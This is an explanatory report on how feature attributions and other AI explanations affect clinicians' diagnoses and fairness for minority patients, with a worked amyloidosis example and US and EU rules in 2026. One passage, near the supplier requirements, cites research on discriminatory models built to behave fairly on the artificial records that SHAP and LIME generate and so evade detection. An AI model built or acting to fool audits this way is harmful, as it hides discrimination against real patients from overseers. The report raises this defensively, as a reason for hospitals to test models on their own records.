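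After making a diagnosis, participants saw a suggestion from an AI system. The researchers randomly assigned them to a system that was right 47% of the time or to an artificially improved version that was right 84% of the time. The 47% system was about equally accurate for all skin tones. It raised primary care doctors' accuracy on the eight main diseases from 13% to 22%, but widened the gap in their accuracy between light and dark skin by 5 percentage points. The gap did not widen significantly for dermatologists.

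This result shows why the calculation above may not hold for doctors. They may not use a model's advice equally well for two groups, even if the model is equally accurate for both. Groh and colleagues suggest that the AI prompted primary care doctors to consider diseases they did not know how to rule out in dark skin. The experiment did not test this directly, but doctors who saw mostly or only white patients were 7 points less accurate on dark skin.

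Xu and colleagues found that the gap narrowed with AI advice, from 3.3 to 1.7 points for the public and from 4.6 to 2.9 points for primary care doctors. They note that it also narrowed among the primary care doctors in Groh and colleagues' study who used the 84% version, and suggest that the effect depends on the AI's accuracy.

Xu and colleagues chose the images shown to doctors in their study so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time. On the four main diseases, the model's actual balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across the diseases) was only 48%, with 49% for light skin and 43% for dark skin. Doctors would therefore see many more wrong suggestions in ordinary use, especially for dark skin, and the narrower gap may not hold under those conditions. The reported gaps also combine all four displays, so they do not show whether any kind of explanation made a difference.

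### Why people rely too much on explanations

Doctors and models can make the same mistake independently, so agreeing with a wrong AI suggestion is not always over-reliance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, found that doctors' diagnoses matched the AI's wrong suggestion in 56.9% of cases when the doctors could see it and 40.4% when it was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant.

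One proposed cause of over-reliance is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer you see. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning people to see the AI's suggestion before or after making their own diagnosis. They called people "deferential" if they never gave a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Among the public, seeing the AI's suggestion first raised the share of deferential people by an average of 8.4 points, but the increase was not significant. Among doctors, the largest increase was 19.0 points, with written explanations. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, Xu describes this as particularly strong deference.

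But the 153 doctors were divided among eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so a difference of 19 points is three or four doctors. The measure also doesn't separate deference to the AI from the difficulty of the images. A doctor who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each of two or three such images would get them all wrong about three quarters of the time, and would then be counted as deferential. This may partly explain why Xu and colleagues found that deferential people were less accurate without AI. Accuracy in the final round was about the same in both orders. The experiment therefore does test anchoring, but it is only weak evidence that anchoring harms doctors' diagnoses.

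People may also mistake a plausible explanation for a correct one. In Xu and colleagues' study, three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the prediction was correct but the explanation was low-quality, written explanations improved the public's accuracy by 11.7 points more than heatmaps did. This suggests that people found even poor text convincing. Xu and colleagues propose that a written explanation feels like a complete story, while users have to interpret a heatmap themselves. They did not assign quality at random, so differences between the images could also have contributed.

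Explanations that seem implausible may also fail to persuade doctors. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, doctors did not follow an AI's suggested prescription significantly more often when they were shown which patient data had influenced it. Several said the listed data did not seem physiologically plausible. The researchers also suggested that doctors facing many demanding decisions may quickly form a habit of using or ignoring the explanation.

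The evidence on time pressure is mostly indirect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, links over-reliance in three studies to very reassuring explanations or to time pressure. None of the main experiments in this section randomly assigned clinicians to different time limits.

Lack of training is a plausible cause, but training may not be enough. In a user survey for *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life in ALS*, clinicians needed an additional verbal explanation to understand SHAP values well enough. By contrast, clinicians who tested the Sepsis ImmunoScore's display almost always interpreted SHAP values correctly, so the difficulty probably depends on the display and the question. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which flawed suggestions from a language model lowered the accuracy of doctors who had received training in AI.

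### Has anyone tested unequal explanations?

To test whether poorer explanations harm minority patients, researchers would have to give clinicians worse explanations for one patient group while keeping the predictions equally accurate for both groups. No published experiment appears to have done this, and the closest studies varied other things.

| Experiment | Explanation | AI advice | Patients |
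|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Heatmap or none, at random | Ordinary or biased | Same cases with and without heatmaps |
| Xu and colleagues | Four displays, at random | Right or wrong | Light and dark skin |
| Groh and colleagues | None | 47% or 84% accurate, at random | Light and dark skin |
| Chanda and colleagues | Sources for every answer, rated by doctors | Right or wrong | Not compared by group |

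In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) showed 50 doctors a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a White man or a Black woman, and then gave them advice from GPT-4. Because the study varied the patient, it can show whether advice affects the two patients' care differently, but not whether the quality of an explanation matters.

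The claim that poorer explanations harm minority patients is therefore an inference from separate findings. The fidelity audits show that explanations can describe a model less accurately for some groups, and the experiments in this section show that explanations can change decisions. *Are Explanations Faithful Across Skin Tones?* measured fidelity for skin images, but without clinicians. It found that differences between skin tones depended heavily on the model and the fidelity measure. In their audit, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer and assumed that explanation quality would affect the officer's decisions.

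The JAMA trial is a reason to doubt that the harm is large. If accurate heatmaps barely help clinicians notice a bias, clinicians lose little protection when the heatmaps are inaccurate. A convincing explanation of a wrong prediction could do more damage, especially in groups for which the model is often wrong.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes making poor explanations by shuffling the scores among a patient's features, then showing them to clinicians without saying they were altered. Such a trial could do this for randomly chosen patients in each group and check whether it harmed decisions more in one group than in another.

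The trial would have to be large. In the JAMA trial, the margin of error for the effect of heatmaps on biased predictions was about 5 points. If a trial of that size split its cases equally between two patient groups, the margin for the difference in effect between them would be about 10 points, because each group would have half the data and the comparison would include the uncertainty from both. Reducing it to 5 points would take about four times as many clinicians, unless having each clinician assess patients from both groups made the comparison more precise.

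### When explanations do help

Some experiments found that explanations improved clinicians' decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists assessed 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with detailed dermatological explanations than with a standard AI system. The review of human–AI collaboration describes a study that varied whether the advice was right. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

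Other studies found more trust or confidence without a clear gain in accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations increased dermatologists' trust and confidence, but Xu and colleagues cite it as finding no significant difference in diagnostic performance between kinds of AI support. In an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when saliency maps were added, but the additional gain from the maps was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the review that reports this experiment, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

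Explanations can also help doctors judge how far to trust their own diagnosis. Among primary care doctors in Xu and colleagues' study, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. This could be useful even if the diagnosis does not improve, because a doctor who recognizes that they may be wrong can order another test or ask a colleague.

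Clinicians value explanations. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, most cardiovascular specialists who discussed combining several kinds of explanation considered SHAP excellent for a quick overview. For less certain cases, some wanted "what-if" explanations, which show how the prediction would change with different inputs. The interviews did not test whether the explanations improved decisions.

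The case for explanations is stronger for developers and auditors, because they can look at many patients at once. *Why Should I Trust You?* describes how LIME exposed a text classifier's reliance on message headers, and a search for feature importance disparities found a subgroup for which previous offences had unusually high importance. In heart surgery, *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* notes that SHAP can reveal implausible model behaviour and help teams discuss individual cases in meetings.

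An auditor could find the age bias in the JAMA trial without heatmaps by plotting the predicted probability of pneumonia against age, which would show a jump at 80. If the heatmaps then highlighted the bones in hundreds of older patients, that would suggest the model was using the bones to recognise age. A developer could test this by altering the bones in the images and checking whether the predictions changed.

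## How should a clinician read an attribution for a minority patient or a rare disease?

A clinician usually has one patient and one attribution chart, whereas an auditor can compare hundreds of records. The chart can reveal a wrongly entered value or suggest a symptom to ask about. It cannot show whether the prediction is right, which is the hardest thing to know when the patient belongs to a small group and the suspected disease is rare.

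### One chart, bar by bar

The patient, the tool and the numbers in this example are invented. A 64-year-old Black woman in the United States is short of breath, and an ultrasound shows that her heart wall is unusually thick. Her doctor suspects transthyretin amyloidosis, a rare disease in which a misfolded protein builds up in the heart muscle. The hospital estimates the risk of this disease with a logistic regression tool. Its developers trained it on 20,000 patients who had heart ultrasounds, of whom 200 had the disease. Only 800 of the patients were Black, and 12 of those had the disease.

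| Input | SHAP value (log-odds) | Running total | Running total as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | | −5.0 | 0.7% |
| Heart wall 15 mm thick | +1.4 | −3.6 | 2.7% |
| High NT-proBNP (a blood marker of heart strain) | +0.9 | −2.7 | 6.3% |
| Age 64 | −0.7 | −3.4 | 3.2% |
| High blood pressure | −0.6 | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| Three earlier heart scans | +0.5 | −3.5 | 2.9% |
| Female | −0.3 | −3.8 | 2.2% |
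| No carpal tunnel surgery | −0.1 | −3.9 | 2.0% |

The tool recommends further tests at a risk of 5% or more, so it does not recommend them here.

The base value is the model's average output for the 20,000 patients, most of whom are White and older than she is, so it is not the usual risk for someone like her. In the training data, 1.5% of Black patients had the disease, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9% to 2.6%.

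The bars for wall thickness and NT-proBNP show that these two results, which her doctor already knew, raised the prediction most. They do not show that the model detected amyloidosis, because long-standing high blood pressure also thickens the heart wall and many kinds of heart failure raise NT-proBNP.

Her age lowers the prediction because she is younger than the average patient in the data, who is 74. This describes the model correctly but may be falsely reassuring. Most patients in the training data had the non-inherited form of the disease, which usually appears late in life. About 3% to 4% of Black Americans carry a variant of the TTR gene that can cause an inherited form, sometimes at a younger age. The tool has no genetic input, so its attribution chart cannot include a bar for the variant.

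High blood pressure lowers the predicted risk of amyloidosis because it is another possible explanation for a thick heart wall. But doctors who accept that explanation may never test for amyloidosis, and the training data would then record the patient as not having it. The negative attribution could partly reflect this lack of testing, and it does not mean that high blood pressure protects against the disease.

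Without the bars for age and blood pressure, the total would be −2.6, or a risk of 6.9%, and the tool would recommend tests. Its actual recommendation therefore depends on two patterns that may not hold for her. The 6.9% isn't a corrected estimate, because a model trained on more patients like her would probably differ in other ways too.

The bar for earlier scans reflects how often doctors examined her heart, so a patient with an identical heart but no earlier scans would receive a lower score. The bar for sex has a similar problem, because the excess of men among diagnosed patients may partly reflect who gets tested.

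The input with the shortest bar could change the prediction most. Carpal tunnel syndrome, a trapped nerve in the wrist, can appear years before the heart disease. Surgery for it adds 2.0 to the log-odds in this model, but only 5% of the background patients have had it. Not having had it is therefore close to average, so its attribution is only $2.0 \times (0 - 0.05) = -0.1$. If this patient had had the operation, her predicted risk would be 13%. She might also have had numb hands for years without seeing a surgeon, and a doctor who ignored the bar because it ranks last would miss a reason to ask about them.

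### Why a plausible chart does not confirm the prediction

A cardiologist could find a sensible reason for every bar in this chart, and the patient could still have amyloidosis. How much a plausible chart should raise confidence depends on how often the tool produces one when it is wrong:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{plausible})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{plausible})} = \frac{P(\text{plausible} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{plausible} \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

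Suppose 80% of a model's predictions are right, and its attribution charts look plausible for 95% of the right predictions and 90% of the wrong ones. A plausible chart then raises the probability that a prediction is right from 80% to only 81%, while an implausible chart lowers it to 67%. A strange bar is therefore a good reason to check the record for errors, such as a laboratory value in the wrong units, but an ordinary chart is only weak evidence that the prediction is right.

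An attribution also does not show what effect a treatment would have. In this model, each doubling of NT-proBNP adds 0.45 to the log-odds. If a diuretic halved the patient's level, her predicted risk would fall from 2.0% to 1.3%, but the drug would not remove the protein from her heart.

### Six questions, in order

The order matters because a poor answer to an early question makes the later ones less useful.

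1. *Is the prediction accurate and calibrated for patients like this one?* An explanation of an unreliable prediction has little value for a treatment decision. Suppose the supplier tested the tool on 5,000 other patients and it found 40 of the 50 who had the disease (80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 90%). Among the 200 Black patients in the test, it found two of three. That is 67%, with an interval of 9% to 99%. The tool predicted 1.8 cases in this group, but three or more would occur by chance 27% of the time even if it were perfectly calibrated. The honest answer is that nobody knows how well it works for her.

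2. *Who is in the comparison population?* As the lactate example showed, different background data can reverse the sign of a bar. Here, a comparison with Black patients whose average age was 66 would shrink the age bar from −0.7 to −0.14, but her predicted risk would still be 2.0%.

3. *Is the scale probability or log-odds?* A reader could take the +1.4 for wall thickness to mean 1.4 percentage points, but it multiplies the odds by about four. The clinician should also ask whether the developers rebalanced the data and, if so, whether they corrected the probabilities afterwards. If they had balanced the classes and made no correction, the same seven bars could lead to a predicted risk of 67%, because the base value alone would rise by 4.6.

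4. *Does the ranking survive retraining?* The bars for age and blood pressure differ by only 0.1. If that difference varied between retrained models with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 37% of the models would put the two in the opposite order. The doctor should treat them as tied. For wall thickness and NT-proBNP, which differ by 0.5, the figure would be about 5%.

5. *Did the supplier report fidelity by group, with the number of patients?* SHAP values add up to the prediction only if the display shows them all. Listing just the three inputs that raised this patient's risk would imply a risk of 10%, although the model's prediction is 2.0%. A test on 200 patients could easily miss a difference between groups in how often this happens.

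6. *Could an input stand in for ancestry, access to care or testing habits?* One check is to ask whether the value would differ if the same patient had attended another hospital. The number of earlier scans could easily differ, and so could a history of surgery. The thickness of her heart wall would not, apart from measurement error.

The last question also applies to the outcome the model predicts, because a hospital can record a disease only if someone diagnoses it:

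$$P(\text{recorded}) = P(\text{disease}) \times P(\text{diagnosed} \mid \text{disease})$$

If 2% of patients in each of two groups have amyloidosis, but doctors diagnose 80% of cases in one group and 40% in the other, the records will show rates of 1.6% and 0.8%. A model that matches those records perfectly will underestimate the second group's risk by more than half. Comparing its predictions with the same records will not reveal the error.

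For this patient, the tool's 2.0% is a poor reason to stop investigating. The doctor can ask about numbness in her hands and a family history of heart disease, then decide on clinical grounds whether to test for amyloidosis. If the tests confirm the disease, the doctor can order a genetic test for the variant that the tool left out.

### What a hospital should require of a supplier

A clinician cannot answer most of these questions from the screen, so the hospital has to get the answers before it buys the tool.

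| Requirement | What the supplier should provide |
|---|---|
| Results by group and outcome | Numbers of patients and cases, errors of each kind and calibration, all with confidence intervals |
| Background data | Who the patients are, how many there are, and what share have the outcome |
| Scale and rebalancing | The units of the bars, any change to the class mix, and any later correction of the probabilities |
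| Consistency | How far rankings agree between models retrained on new samples, overall and by group |
| Fidelity | Results by group for the explanation that clinicians actually see |
| Updates | New results whenever the model or its explanation method changes |

The disease should be about as common among the test patients as among the patients the model will be used on. Rai and colleagues evaluated their lung-cancer models on 1,682 patients with cancer and 1,682 without, which is a reasonable way to measure sensitivity and specificity. But if both were 80%, then 80% of positive results would be correct in that test set, compared with about 2.4% in a population where 0.6% of patients have cancer.

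To check consistency, a hospital could ask the supplier for the overlap and rank agreement measures that Rai and colleagues used. The supplier should calculate them for models trained on different samples with the same share of cases, each as large as the real training set.

Some groups will be too small for a useful estimate of sensitivity. To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 percentage points, a supplier needs about 61 patients with the disease. If 1.5% of Black patients have it and Black patients make up 4% of the population, the supplier needs about 4,100 Black patients, from a population of just over 100,000. Several hospitals would probably have to pool their data. A supplier's report can acceptably say that there were too few patients to tell, but reporting "no significant difference" based on three cases is misleading.

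A supplier also cannot promise every kind of fairness at once. Popoola and Sheppard cite proofs that a model cannot in general combine calibration, equal error rates and equal shares of positive predictions when the disease is more common in one group. A hospital therefore has to decide what matters most for each use. Calibration is essential when doctors use the predicted risk to decide whether to treat, while missed cases deserve the most attention in screening.

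Charts from the supplier are not independent evidence of fairness either. Popoola and Sheppard describe research in which SHAP and LIME failed to reveal discriminatory models designed to evade detection. Such a model can discriminate against real patients but behave fairly on the artificial records these tools create. A hospital can guard against this by running the model on its own past patients' records and comparing the predictions with the actual outcomes. To find disease that doctors missed, it would also need to test a random sample of patients regardless of their scores.

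Reporting guidelines cover part of this list. TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for studies of clinical prediction models. Under it, researchers should report performance with confidence intervals, including in key sociodemographic groups, and the numbers of participants and outcome events. Those who correct for class imbalance should explain why and how, and report any recalibration. But the checklist has no separate item on a SHAP chart's background data or on whether the chart's ranking persists after retraining, so a study can follow the checklist without answering the second and fourth questions.

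Two other guidelines cover later stages. DECIDE-AI (2022), for the first small studies of a tool in live use, asks researchers to report how often users disagreed with the tool and why. CONSORT-AI (2020), for randomised trials, asks them to report any analysis of the tool's errors. All three guide what researchers publish and do not certify that a product is safe.

### US rules in late 2026

The United States is about to end the federal requirement closest to this list. Since January 2025, federally certified health-record software has had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool it offers, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include the tool's funder, performance and known risks. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists the use of demographic data, unsuitable uses, and the training and test data.

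In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) published a rule, HTI-5, that removes this requirement from 28 December. The rule also ends developers' duty to apply risk management to these tools. Risk management includes checks for declining performance, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

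ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments on the subject opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were a hospital's purchasing and safety teams rather than bedside doctors. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the information to a nutrition label in a letter about the proposal. ONC had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and eventually removed 14, but it went ahead with this change.

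The commenters make a strong point. A doctor on a night shift has no time to study training data, but a purchasing committee can compare several tools before any patient is involved. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts and ask for them again with every update. Even the old requirement would have left some of the six questions unanswered, because a description of the training data need not identify the background data used for a SHAP chart.

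Many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. Under a 2016 law, certain software for health professionals is not a device if, among other conditions, the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A SHAP chart alone is weak support for such a review because it omits the tool's error rate and the evidence for each pattern the tool learned.

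For tools outside FDA review, the main federal protection is the nondiscrimination rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It forbids healthcare providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through patient care decision support tools. Providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This duty would cover the hypothetical amyloidosis tool because it uses age and sex. A simple search for such variables might miss a tool that inferred ancestry from other inputs, but the ban on discrimination would still apply.

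Hospitals can learn more by recording what happens when people overrule a tool. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps to decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. A hospital that kept similar records by patient group could see whether doctors reversed the tool's advice more often for some groups. It would still have to follow up the patients to learn whether the doctors or the tool had been right.

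### EU rules in late 2026

The EU is slowly moving towards more disclosure. Its AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. Taylor Wessing explains that these include AI medical devices that need approval from an independent body, as the vast majority do. The Act applies in addition to the existing rules for medical devices.

The EU AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and give users instructions that cover accuracy. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain the output and, where appropriate, report performance for specific groups of people. The Act doesn't require a SHAP chart, and supplying one would not replace the information on performance.

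The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), they will apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028. If a device model is already lawfully on the market by then, units of it can still be sold without meeting the duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a tool after that date and have no right under the Act to see its results by patient group, so it would need to ask for them in the contract.

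The same regulation makes it easier to check for bias. EU law treats ethnicity, health and genetic data as sensitive, which can discourage suppliers from collecting the information they need to compare groups. A new article lets suppliers process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, though it does not require them to check for bias. They must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

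These arrangements may change again. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making the medical-device rules the main framework for devices and limiting how far the AI Act applies to them. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament would vote in December on reforming the device rules.

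The AI Act gives patients a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but only for systems on a separate list. That list includes emergency triage but not medical devices in general. The right covers the system's role in the decision and the main elements of that decision, which is different from a score for every input.

### Should clinicians rely on validation instead?

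Some researchers think clinicians should not use explanations of individual predictions. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that current methods cannot justify trust in a single prediction. They warn that a doctor may assume the model found the right thing in the region a heatmap highlights. They recommend thorough validation instead, and see explanations as useful mainly for developers and auditors.

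The philosopher Alex John London made a related argument in 2019, using aspirin as an example. Doctors prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience had shown that it relieved pain. By the same reasoning, a hospital can use a model that nobody fully understands if good studies show that it helps patients.

The clinician trials support this view, since heatmaps did little to protect doctors from biased predictions. But validation is weakest for minority patients and patients with rare diseases. If the test set has only three such cases, a doctor cannot judge whether to trust the tool from an attribution chart or from a measured sensitivity of 67%. Validation can also miss a shortcut, such as a hospital's label on its images, that works equally well in the training and test data, and it reproduces any underdiagnosis in the records. These problems are reasons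 to collect better validation data and to let auditors use explanations, but one patient's chart still cannot replace evidence that the tool works.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin proposes instead using models simple enough to read directly. She argues that a separate explanation must be wrong for some cases, because if it always matched the complex model, nobody would need the complex model. In her experience, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful inputs such as age and laboratory results.

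Rich Caruana and colleagues showed in 2015 that a model made of readable curves could predict pneumonia deaths about as accurately as more complex methods. The model predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, but doctors could see this effect in the model itself and remove it before anyone used the model on patients.

Readable models are harder to build for scans and free text, where a single pixel or word means little on its own. People can also trust a readable model too much. In a 2021 experiment on apartment prices, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that participants who could see how a simple model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes than those who could not. The researchers suggested that the extra information overwhelmed the participants who saw it. The participants were not clinicians, so doctors might do better with a model of a disease they know.

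The amyloidosis tool is a readable model with seven weights. A cardiologist who saw that high blood pressure lowered the predicted risk could question that weight before the hospital bought the tool, which is an advantage over a complex network. But the weight would still be based almost entirely on data from White patients, and 12 patients with the disease are too few to show what it should be for Black patients.
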